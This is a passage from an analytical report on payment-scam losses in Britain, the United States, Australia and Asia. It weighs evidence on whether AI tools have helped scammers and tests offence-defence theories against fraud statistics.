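If criminals moved from impersonation to fake investments and fake shops as impersonation became harder, malicious payee losses should have risen as redirection losses fell. In 2022 both fell, redirection losses by £44m and malicious payee losses by £54m. They began to move in opposite directions in 2023, when redirection losses fell by £42m and malicious payee losses rose by £17m. From 2023 to 2025 redirection losses fell by another £59m, while malicious payee losses rose by £176m, about three times as much. Displacement could explain all of that rise only if the criminals who moved took far more money than before.

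Fraudsters may have moved to payments that the reimbursement requirement doesn't cover. Losses from international and same-bank transfers rose from £29m in 2023 to £79m in 2025. That £50m increase equals 43% of the £117m rise in APP losses over the same period. It is an upper limit on this kind of displacement, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. Losses through Faster Payments, which the rule mostly covers, rose by £81m, although many of those cases began before the rule.

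The promise of refunds could also have encouraged victims to report small losses they used to ignore. If so, purchase cases should have risen soon after October 2024 and the average loss should have fallen. But purchase cases were 7% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and the average loss rose from £559 to £661. The £100 that firms can deduct from a refund may have discouraged some small claims. When cases jumped in the second half of 2025, the average loss rose again, to about £680. Growing awareness of the rule may have added some reports, but it does not explain larger losses per case.

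### Late reporting and the 2021 peak

UK Finance says that late reporting alone does not explain the rapid rise in malicious payee scams in 2025, and the data support that view. Victims usually discover purchase scams within days, yet losses from them have risen every year since 2020. Investment losses also rose too abruptly for late reporting alone to explain.

Late reporting makes a sudden change in losses look gradual. Suppose, for example, that criminals steal £60m through investment scams in every half-year until the end of 2023, and £90m in each one after that. If a third of the losses reach the statistics in the half-year of the scam and a third in each of the next two, recorded losses would go from £60m to £70m, £80m and then £90m. In the real data, investment losses rose from £63m to £95m between two consecutive half-years.

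Several unusually large cases closing together, or a change in how banks handled old claims, could produce this jump. The average investment loss rose by 39% between the two half-years, which suggests that large cases contributed. The mandatory refund rule replaced the voluntary code during that half-year, so some banks may have handled old claims differently, although UK Finance does not mention any such change.

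Losses to investment scams in 2025 were 94% higher than in 2022 but only 29% higher than at the 2021 peak, before ChatGPT was released. Fake cryptocurrency funds are a common type of investment scam, and cryptocurrency prices were high in 2021 and again in 2024 and 2025, so investor enthusiasm could explain part of both peaks.

### AI and long persuasion

The press release for the annual report (UK Finance, 2026) quotes two sellers of fraud detection, and both blame a change in criminals' methods. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch says that banks are "winning the fight against traditional fraud" but that criminals have shifted to manipulating people. Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin refers to the "technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy" and names AI. The overall trend fits their account, but the data by type of scam fit it less well.

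If cheap automated conversation lets scam compounds pursue people they used to drop, it should first produce more cases with lower average losses. Romance scams match this well, with cases rising by 52% and the average loss falling by 29% from 2023 to 2025. But romance cases grew by 25% a year between 2020 and 2022, compared with 20% a year since. Payments per case also rose before chatbots, from 5.7 in 2020 to 8.3 in 2022, and then to 9.7 in 2025.

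Investment scams show the opposite pattern, with 46% more cases than in 2023 and a 41% higher average loss. The way banks classify scams could explain some of the difference. A scam that starts as a romance and ends in a fake investment can go into either category. If banks began to record more of the large ones as investment scams, the romance average would fall and the investment average would rise. Counting both types together avoids this problem, and their combined average loss rose by 22%, which does not match the prediction.

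A more direct test is to compare investment and romance scams with purchase and advance fee scams, the malicious payee scams that need less conversation. If AI mainly makes long persuasion easier, investment and romance losses should have grown faster. The last column shows how far investment and romance losses in 2025 were above or below what they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as purchase and advance fee losses.

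| Growth to 2025 from | Investment and romance | Purchase and advance fee | Difference in 2025 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +105% | +141% | £46m below |
| 2021 | +29% | +83% | £111m below |
| 2022 | +79% | +78% | £2m above |
| 2023 | +81% | +51% | £43m above |

The data clearly support the AI explanation only if 2023 is the starting year. There is a good argument for that year, because if victims take about 18 months to report, scams that used the first capable chatbots would have reached the statistics mostly from 2024. The extra growth since 2023 is then £43m, or 7% of all APP losses in 2025.

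The calculation assumes that without AI the two groups would have grown at the same rate, but they had not done so before. Investment and romance losses rose by 59% in 2021 and fell by 28% in 2022, while purchase and advance fee losses rose by 31% and then 3%. Swings of this size could easily produce a difference of £43m. Late reporting, however, tends to make that difference too low, since many investment scams from 2025 have not yet been reported.

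AI may also help with purchase and advance fee scams, for example by writing listings and making photographs of cars and holiday homes. The comparison would then understate AI's total effect, because it tests only whether AI has helped long persuasion more than quick deception. The impersonation figures also have no separate category for family-emergency calls, in which a cloned voice should help most. Banks probably record these calls under "other impersonation". Losses in that category have barely changed since 2024, but a fall in losses to fake tax officials could be hiding a rise in losses to fake relatives.

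The newest figures do not strengthen the evidence for AI-driven persuasion. Losses to investment scams were 29% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while combined losses to purchase and advance fee scams were 38% higher. Business Quarter gives no separate figure for romance scams, but combined losses to romance scams and the four redirection types were about £90m, only slightly more than in the first half of 2025.

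## Counts of AI use in scams and trends in other countries

British loss figures show which scams grew, but not which criminals used AI. Some police forces and companies have tried to count AI use directly. Comparing countries also helps, because criminals everywhere can use the same AI tools, while the defences of banks, phone networks and police vary by country.

### 22,364 complaints to the FBI

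People can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to include a count of complaints related to AI. There were 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893m, out of about 1m complaints and $20.9bn of losses in total. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
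|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7m | 0.7% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
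| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is roughly the American equivalent of CEO, invoice and mandate scams. It has the lowest share of AI-related complaints in the table, and one loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled its AI-related losses.

The FBI says that each complaint has one crime type, but its AI figures by type add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799m, which leaves 40% of AI-related complaints outside any published type. The listed types also cover only about 768,000 of the 1,008,597 complaints overall. The percentages in the table are still comparable.

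Only some of these crimes would count as APP fraud in Britain. The AI-related total includes 1,764 extortion complaints and 1,204 about stolen personal data. About 74% of the AI-related losses come from complaints that also mention cryptocurrency.

### Why the count can be too low or too high

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints and add labels where appropriate, but a complaint can get the AI label without evidence that the criminal used AI.

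The count is probably far too low in one respect, because victims seldom know whether a person or AI wrote the messages they received. All 34 scam compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to gangs in Southeast Asia, cost Americans $7.2bn in 2025. If most of those gangs use a chatbot, AI was involved in far more than 7% of investment losses, even if only to translate messages.

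The FBI similarly argues that the gap between $632m and more than $8bn shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap alone cannot show this, because it would be just as wide if most of the criminals had not used AI.

The definition can also make the count too high. Fake investment funds often claim to trade with AI, and a victim who reports losing money to an "AI trading bot" has referred to AI even if the scammers used none. Other victims may blame AI for an ordinary edited video.

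Very different levels of AI use could produce the same figure. The FBI found that 60 of every 1,000 investment complaints mention AI. Criminals might have used AI in 500 of those 1,000 cases and been noticed in only 60, or they might have used it in 30, with the other 30 complaints describing a fund that only claimed to use AI. The label mainly measures how visible AI was to the victim. That may be why the share is higher for investment fraud, which uses fake celebrity videos, than for romance fraud, where a chatbot's text looks like a person's.

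The FBI's figures for voice cloning are very small, with losses of just over $5m from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. The rates in McAfee's survey, applied to America's roughly 260m adults, would imply about 20m victims, so $5m would be an average loss of 25 cents each. Many victims never report to the FBI, but underreporting cannot plausibly explain such a gap.

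### Counts by other police forces

City of London Police (2026) gives a narrower count. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 fraud reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 the year before, and the losses in those reports rose from £1.2m to £9.6m. Investment fraud was again the largest group, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures.

Those 956 reports are about 0.3% of the reports people make directly to Report Fraud in a year. The FBI's share of 2.2% is about eight times as high. American criminals are unlikely to use AI eight times as often as those who target Britain, so the difference probably comes largely from how the two organisations ask about, record and label AI use. The fivefold rise in British reports is also hard to interpret, because criminals probably did use AI more but the public also heard more about it, and either could lead more victims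 to mention it.

A better count would come from cases in which investigators examined the evidence. Hong Kong's police have come closest, keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, they had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. Two were the fake video conferences at Arup and another multinational. In the third, a gang had used face-swapping software to apply for loans in other people's names. That crime involved HK$200,000 and would not count as APP fraud. Police had also found 21 deepfake videos of officials or celebrities but had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

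Singapore's police do not keep such a count. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), the minister said that identifying AI-generated content takes detailed forensic work, which many investigations do not need and which may be inconclusive. Hong Kong does not count every crime involving AI either. In *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content* (July 2026), its government said that police do not break down blackmail cases by AI use because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

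*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 published cases of AI and deepfake fraud worldwide between 2019 and 2025. These cases can show which methods criminals have tried. But 167 cases in seven years is a small number compared with the 22,364 complaints made to the FBI in one year, so the collection depends heavily on which frauds someone chose to document.

### Do gangs that buy AI earn more?

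Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments and sells the data, measures scam gangs' use of AI without relying on victims. Gangs often pay for tools in cryptocurrency, so the company can see which ones sent money to sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, presents the company's comparison of those gangs with the rest.

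| | Scams that paid AI sellers | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per operation | $3.2m | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median income per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average number of transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first claim better. Daily income and the number of transfers per day are both about nine times as high, which suggests the typical payment was about the same size in both groups. If AI mainly made scams more persuasive, payments might be larger as well as more frequent. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average.

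Neither claim follows from the ratios, because large gangs may buy more AI tools. For example, suppose 10 large gangs earn $5m each, 100 small gangs earn $500,000 each, and AI adds nothing to anyone's income. If six of the large gangs and five of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average $2.95m and the other gangs about $680,000. That is a ratio of 4.3, close to what Chainalysis found.

The rest of the testimony suggests that this happens. Scams that buy phishing kits, which are ready-made fake websites, take in 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk take in 238 times as much. The gangs that buy kits are probably organised businesses, while many of the regular scams are probably tiny, so the kits alone are unlikely to explain the 688-fold difference.

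Burns Koven also notes that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels, which Chainalysis cannot see, so a gang that buys a chatbot subscription by card counts as a scam without AI. If such gangs earn more because of AI, they raise the average of the comparison group and make the ratio too low. This bias is probably much smaller than the selection effect.

INTERPOL has since published the same ratio without these qualifications. Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025* (2026) cites INTERPOL's threat assessment as finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If the figure comes from Chainalysis, it measures income, not profit, and it compares gangs that differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

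Chainalysis could run a better test with data it probably already has. It could follow each gang's income before and after its first payment to an AI seller and compare the change with that of gangs of similar size and growth that had not yet paid one. The test would still be imperfect, since gangs may buy AI tools at the same time as they hire more workers, which could also raise their income.

### The United States

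The American figures below cover many kinds of online crime, the Australian figures combine scam reports from several organisations, and the British figures cover only APP fraud, so their levels are not comparable and the trends are more informative.

| Losses | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FBI) | $6.9bn | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | +103% |
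| Australia | A$1.8bn | A$3.1bn | A$2.7bn | A$2.0bn | A$2.2bn | −30% |
| Britain (APP fraud) | £583m | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m | +19% |

American losses have doubled since 2022, but they were growing faster in percentage terms before that. They grew from $4.2bn in 2020 by about 57% a year to 2022, and then by about 27% a year to 2025. The yearly increase in dollars did get larger, and fast percentage growth is harder to sustain from a higher base. Still, the annual totals do not show the acceleration one would expect if chatbots had transformed scamming.

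Complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 while losses rose by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. This fits the prediction that gangs would pursue people they used to drop once conversations cost them less. Operation Level Up, an FBI programme against these scams, may also have lowered the average by getting some victims to stop paying earlier. Older people's losses fit the prediction less well. Among complainants aged 60 or over, complaints of all kinds of investment fraud rose by 79%, and the average loss rose from about $194,000 to $208,000.

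The United States has no equivalent of the British reimbursement requirement, so American banks have less financial reason to stop a payment that a customer insists on making. In 2025, losses to government impersonation among Americans aged 60 or over nearly doubled, from $208m to $413m, while British losses to police and bank impersonation fell by 18%. The categories differ, but criminals had the same voice and text tools in both countries, so the tools alone cannot explain the opposite trends.

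### Australia

Australian scam losses peaked in 2022 and fell by about a third over the next two years, as generative AI became widely available. Phone companies had been blocking scam calls under an industry code since 2020, and the government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre, which coordinates agencies and companies, on 1 July 2023. The centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) reports that phone companies blocked 493m scam calls and 154m scam texts in 2025. Reports of scams that began with a call were 74% lower than in 2021.

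None of these measures clearly explains the timing. Losses rose by A$1.3bn in 2022, when call blocking was already under way, and began to fall in 2023 before the centre could have had much effect. Parliament passed the most ambitious reform, the Scams Prevention Framework, in February 2025, after losses had begun to fall. The framework sets binding duties for banks, phone companies and digital platforms, but in March 2026 the government had still not designated the sectors it would cover, and the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* described it as "gathering dust". Most banks introduced a name check only in 2025.

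Australian banks and phone companies have also used conversational AI to waste scammers' time. The phone company TPG Telecom says its trial bots have occupied scammers for a total of seven months, or about 5,000 hours. That is less than 0.2% of one day's work for the 300,000 scam workers assumed earlier. A trial this small cannot have affected national losses, and it does not show what a larger system would do.

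Losses rose again in 2025, by 7.8%. The number of reports with a loss rose by 11%, and the median loss in reports to the centre's own service, Scamwatch, fell from A$500 to A$400. This repeats the pattern of more victims and smaller losses, but total losses fell in the types of scam where automated conversation should help scammers most. Combined investment losses fell by 11%, and romance losses also fell by 11%. Losses to payment redirection, which is similar to British invoice scams, rose by 9%.

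However, losses outside the top five types rose by A$290m, almost twice the total increase in losses. If banks moved some investment cases into that group, investment losses may not have fallen. In 2025, the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, which supplies bank data, also stopped disclosing which members contribute, so a new member could raise the total without any change in crime.

Data from Scamwatch alone are somewhat reassuring, since they do not depend on the exchange. Investment losses that people aged 65 or over reported to Scamwatch fell by 20% in 2024 and by 24% in 2025, to A$50.8m. Over the same two years, investment losses that Americans aged 60 or over reported to the FBI nearly tripled, to $3.5bn. Gangs that write in English can target either country with the same scripts and software.

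### Singapore, Hong Kong and the euro area

Scam cases in Singapore fell in 2025 for the first time in eight years, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Cases fell by 27.6%, to 37,308, and losses by 17.9%, to S$913.1m, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). These falls look larger because 2024 was a record year. The average loss per case rose by about 13%.

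Singapore had recently changed two rules. The Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, can make banks and phone companies pay for phishing losses if they failed in set duties. It covers unauthorised transactions, so a customer like Alan would get nothing from it. The second rule, which Marketing-Interactive described when it was still a bill, applies to him directly. It lets police order a bank to restrict a person's account to stop them from paying a scammer, even if they remain convinced, and police can take into account what the family says. This goes further than the power of British banks to delay a suspicious payment.

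The power took effect in July 2025, so it could have contributed to the fall for only half the year. It should help most with victims whom scammers have frightened or coached, yet cases of official impersonation more than doubled. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026) reports over 3,000 of these cases with an average loss above S$72,000, so they cost victims more than S$216m, nearly a quarter of all scam losses. The ministry also reports deepfakes of executives and officials in live video calls, whereas the scam against Arup used a recorded meeting. But it doesn't give a number for these deepfakes, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

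Hong Kong's fraud cases fell by 2.9% in 2025, the first fall since 2019. But online investment scams, which rely on persuasion, rose by nearly 60%, with losses of HK$3.58bn, according to TVB News' *Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9 percent last year* (2026). Technology crime as a whole fell by 13.9% in the first five months of 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026).

The euro area could provide a cleaner test of name checks, which compare the payee's name with the name on the account. Banks there have had to offer them on transfers since October 2025, about five years after Britain's largest banks. If the checks explain much of the British fall in redirection scams, similar scams should start to fall in the euro area from 2026, even though criminals now have far better AI than in 2020. A much weaker fall would suggest that better AI helps criminals persuade victims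 to ignore a mismatch, or that the checks did less in Britain than their timing implies.

### When a fall in losses is real

Criminals everywhere have access to AI tools, so a real fall in one country's losses would show that losses need not rise when attackers get better tools. It would not show that AI helped the defenders, since call blocking, police powers and name checks need little or no generative AI. Worldwide losses might not have fallen if the gangs had turned to victims elsewhere.

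Even if every gang that left Australia had moved to the United States and stolen as much there, that would explain less than a tenth of the rise in American losses. Australians lost about A$0.9bn less in 2025 than in 2022, which is well under US$1bn, while American losses rose by US$10.6bn.

When banks watch transfers more closely, scammers can also ask for cryptocurrency instead, and losses may disappear from bank statistics without becoming smaller. Police reports and victim surveys should still include these losses. About 20% of Singapore's scam losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, compared with 54% of losses reported to the FBI. In reports to Scamwatch, cryptocurrency and the exchanges that sell it accounted for A$121m of losses, slightly more than bank transfers.

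The American cryptocurrency figure may be too high. Chainalysis has identified at least $14bn in cryptocurrency scams worldwide for 2025 and expects the total to exceed $17bn. The FBI's $11.4bn is 67% to 81% of those totals, a surprisingly large share for one country. Some complaints may mention cryptocurrency when the victim paid another way, and Chainalysis probably misses many scams.

Cash machines that sell cryptocurrency are a new and fast-growing route for scam payments. Australia had about 20 in 2019 and more than 2,000 in 2026. The country's financial intelligence agency estimated that 85% of the heaviest users were either money mules or victims following scammers' instructions. It has limited cash deposits to A$5,000. In the United States, reported losses through the machines rose by 58% in 2025, to $389m.

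Gold is an even simpler way around banks' checks. Singapore's police counted at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims bought gold bars and handed them to scammers, who use gold partly because it is harder to trace. The FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold or cash, with losses of $312m, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. Singapore's total seems to include the gold cases, so the shift to gold would not explain why the total fell. A bank's own figures might miss these cases, because the customer's payment goes to a genuine gold dealer.

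Reported cases could also fall without scams becoming less common, if victims gave up on reporting or turned to other services. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases* (2025) that it has no estimate of how many victims don't report, so Singapore can't rule this out. But a fall of more than a quarter in one year would need a large change in victims' behaviour, and people who have lost tens of thousands of dollars usually have good reason to call the police.

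A survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics provides an independent check on the country's scam reports. Like the British household survey, it includes victims who never reported a scam. The bureau estimated that 596,600 people, or 2.7% of those covered, were scam victims in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. About 71% of them had notified an authority or heard from one. The survey counts victims, not money, and about half of the fall came from phishing, so it is weak evidence about large investment losses. But it makes it less likely that Australia's improvement since 2022 was only a fall in reporting.

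## What payment fraud can and cannot say about whether AI favours offence or defence

Between 2022 and 2025, scam losses fell in Australia and doubled in the United States, although criminals could use the same AI tools against people in both countries. Theories of the offence-defence balance try to explain what, besides the available technology, determines whether attackers or defenders gain. Researchers developed most of these theories for war and hacking, where outcomes are hard to count. Fraud losses have been published for several years, so they offer an unusual chance to test the theories.

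### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. Better AI can act like extra investment, because each side gets more done for the same money. In their software model, a program has a fixed number of flaws and both sides search for them independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they find different flaws. Eventually the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has none left to use.

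They expect missile defence to work differently. Each interceptor may miss, so if both sides fire more, more missiles get through. The table applies their two formulas to a program with ten flaws and to interceptors that hit half the time. One unit of effort finds one flaw or fires one missile.

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
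| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

Defence wins in the end if two main conditions hold. Fully protecting a point must stop attacks there, and defenders must be able to protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that later work could examine phishing and other social engineering, in which attackers deceive people.

Malicious redirection, such as invoice fraud, roughly meets both conditions. The points to protect are the limited number of firms that hold accounts. Criminals seem to have taken advantage while some firms had no name check, and redirection losses fell as more firms adopted one.

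Malicious payee fraud, such as a fake investment, fails the first condition. Banks already score every payment, but a customer like Alan can pass every check and still send the money. This is closer to the missile case. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors, 50 get through. If the attacker fires 200, the defender needs 400 interceptors, two for each missile, to keep the number at 50. Banks have an advantage over the warship because software can score extra payments at almost no cost. But interceptors miss independently, whereas a coached victim may get past the warning, the questions and the phone call with the same story.

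It is harder to test whether defence catches up at high investment, because nobody publishes what criminals spend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues against using deaths in war to measure the balance, and the same objection applies to fraud losses. The balance depends on what each side gets for what it puts in, so if criminals doubled their spending and losses rose by only 19%, defence would have become relatively stronger.

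Banks' returns on extra spending provide a partial test. If the reimbursement requirement caused the whole fall in losses that Frontier Economics measured, each extra pound firms spent on prevention and administration prevented between £1.30 and £1.66 of fraud. Returns that high suggest banks are not yet close to the point where more spending achieves little. The returns would be lower, perhaps zero, if some losses moved to payments the requirement does not cover.

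Even with unlimited investment, defenders may catch up only with particular scams. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that defenders eventually protect a system against a finite set of attacks if every remaining attack has a lasting chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates do not undo those repairs. When new attacks keep appearing, defenders may eventually stop each one and still never be safe from all of them at once.

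British fraud looks like the second case. Police and bank impersonation has declined, but criminals have found a new way to make money by taking deposits for nonexistent cars and holiday rentals. The repairs are also less durable than in the model, because a public warning protects only people who remember it when a fraudster calls.

### Whether the faster adopter wins early

Several authors expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. *The End-State Fallacy*, the AI security company Irregular's summary of an essay by its chief executive, argues that AI could eventually make software very secure but is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders.

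One reason is that attackers need less preparation. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, while attackers do not. Fraud fits this well, since a gang can send 1,000 messages and lose almost nothing if 999 fail, but a bank could not stop 999 legitimate payments to catch one scam.

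*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simple model in which large organisations hold the newest capabilities and small groups lag behind. Defenders benefit from this delay, but lose some of the benefit if AI gives small groups early access. If capabilities grow by 5% a year and small groups are ten years behind, large organisations have 1.63 times the capabilities of small groups. If AI gives small groups half of the capabilities they lack, the ratio falls to 1.24, and if it gives them all of those capabilities, the lead disappears.

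Scammers have almost complete access to AI for writing, since workers in scam compounds use the same ChatGPT as everyone else, some of them for free, but they have almost no access to the payment histories that banks use to detect fraud. Under the model, defenders' lead should therefore shrink most in scams that depend on conversation. However, British losses to investment and romance scams, which depend on conversation, have clearly grown faster than losses to purchase and advance fee scams only if the comparison starts in 2023.

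There is better evidence that attackers gain when defenders are slow to adapt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that organisations outside the technological frontier benefit only partly from the investments of firms such as Apple and Google and still have to invest themselves. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which AI quadruples the rates at which new software weaknesses appear and are attacked. If defenders in that example do not use AI too, the number of weaknesses open to attack grows substantially.

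British payment firms showed a similar difference. Fraud rates fell most at the firms that had the highest rates in 2023, once the reimbursement requirement gave them a reason to act. Many of these firms had been slow to adopt ordinary controls as well as AI, so this is better evidence about slow defenders in general than about AI.

Detecting more fraud may not help if staff cannot handle the extra alerts. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose security staff can repair only a limited number of flaws at a time. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can repair them, the queue grows, staff get worse at choosing what to fix first, and the company may be no safer. Banks could have the same problem with fraud alerts. However, one firm in Frontier's evaluation roughly tripled both its alerts and the fraud it prevented, so its staff and systems seem to have kept up.

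AI could also make alerts cheaper to review. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) suggests that defenders could then set their detectors to flag more payments. The earlier hypothetical bank model caught 80% of scam payments and interrupted about 13,000 honest customers a day. Suppose a looser threshold catches 90% of scams but flags five times as many honest payments, or 65,000 a day. If an AI reviewer then cleared 90% of the flagged honest payments and 5% of the flagged scams, banks would catch 85.5% of scams and interrupt 6,500 honest customers a day. The reviewer would have to work from account data, since asking the customer would itself be an interruption.

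### Checkpoints and who controls them

Almost every domestic transfer passes through two banks, where defenders can inspect it. If these checks favour defence, fraud should fall where criminals can't avoid them and move to payments that bypass them. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Criminals increasingly ask for cryptocurrency, cash or gold, and scam losses fell sharply in 2025 in Singapore, where police can order a bank to restrict a victim's account.

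Transfers within one bank are an important exception. The reimbursement requirement does not cover them, and losses on them rose sharply even though one firm controls the whole checkpoint. Facebook approved a test advert in Britain that it blocked in Australia. Both cases suggest that a checkpoint helps only if its owner has a reason to use it.

In an interview published by Google Cloud, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls software insecurity an economic problem, because companies find it cheaper to be vulnerable when someone else bears the harm. Fraud is good evidence for this view, because receiving banks looked harder for mule accounts once they had to share the cost of refunds.

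Advocates of defensive acceleration want society to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. In the blog post *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants those technologies to work without giving central authorities more power. He argues that these authorities can themselves be dangerous and that free societies do best when defence is easy.

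Payment fraud supports the first part of this programme better than the second. The defences with the best evidence, such as name checks, refund liability and call blocking, work through banks, regulators and phone companies. Defences that people control, such as family code words and scam detectors on phones, might work just as well, but few researchers have measured how much money they save. Centralised defences also have the drawbacks that Buterin worries about, because a bank that can hold Alan's transfer to protect him can also hold a legitimate house deposit.

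Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it. Britain has already tried a very similar rule with banks whose accounts criminals use to receive payments. The British experience suggests that liability can improve security quickly, but Buterin's version would be harder to enforce. Firms can learn what a weak account costs them from hundreds of thousands of APP fraud cases a year. An owner whose equipment has never helped to cause a catastrophe has no such cases to learn from and may ignore the risk.

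Critics of defensive acceleration doubt that better technology is enough. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence, and that strategy and politics largely determine their effects. Fraud trends differ between Britain, Australia and the United States, which is consistent with this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because defences would have to work in every dangerous field at once. Scam losses have moved to cryptocurrency, international transfers and gold, which shows the same difficulty on a small scale.

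### A target that no one can patch

Schneier's views have changed as AI has improved, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018) he expected AI to help defenders more, because defence depended on slow human work that computers could take over. Banks' use of software rather than staff to check billions of payments supports his 2018 argument. In APP fraud, however, the victim is also part of the defence, and AI cannot replace the victim.

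By 2026 Schneier's main argument for defence was that a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever" (*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, 2026). He expects attackers then to move "up the stack" to targets other than software, especially users. He also imagines AI agents that monitor users' behaviour for signs of an attack, but is unsure how they would affect the balance between offence and defence. Banks' behavioural scoring is an early version of such a system, although it may miss a calm victim like Alan.

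If attackers are moving from systems to people, APP fraud should make up a growing share of all payment fraud.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP fraud as a share of payment fraud losses | 35% | 44% | 40% | 39% | 39% | 45% | 48% |

The share has risen by 13 percentage points since 2020, as Schneier's argument predicts. But most of the increase had happened by 2021, before criminals had capable chatbots. The share then fell and stayed flat until 2024, so the recent rise could be the start of a lasting shift or another temporary peak.

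People can also be patched to some extent. The warning that a bank will never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" works like a patch for one scam, and the steep fall in bank impersonation suggests that many people remember it. No similarly short rule would protect people from a bad investment or a dishonest partner, since some investments and partners are genuine. Defenders can also change the victim's environment. For example, an app notice that shows whether the bank is really calling helps even someone who cannot recognise a cloned voice.

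Defenders might also attack the criminals' resources. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI scammers and AI scam-baiters that deceive each other to find and use up the other side's resources. Scammers try to get as much as possible from a resource before defenders find it and shut it down. For APP fraud, the obvious resource to target is the mule account, which scam-baiting bots could help banks find without having to change any victim's mind.

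### What defenders should publish

Banks know more about scams than they publish, partly because criminals could learn from the details. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) studies a similar problem in counterterrorism and concludes that governments should often release information when society can use it better than terrorists can. Whether to release it depends on whether the information concerns how attackers operate, general facts from which either side could discover a weakness, or a particular weakness that the government already knows about.

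Publishing how scams work should easily pass this test, because criminals already know the script and most potential victims do not. Publishing a bank's exact alert threshold should fail it, because a gang could keep each payment just below the threshold and customers could do little with the number.

Information about a known weakness is harder to judge. Lloyds found that fraud reports were far more common on payments to firms without a name check. Criminals could use this finding to choose where to open accounts, but it also put pressure on those firms and their regulator. Shapiro and Siegel describe how published reports on weak security at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The name check now covers almost all transfers, which fits their argument, although regulators also ordered firms to adopt it.

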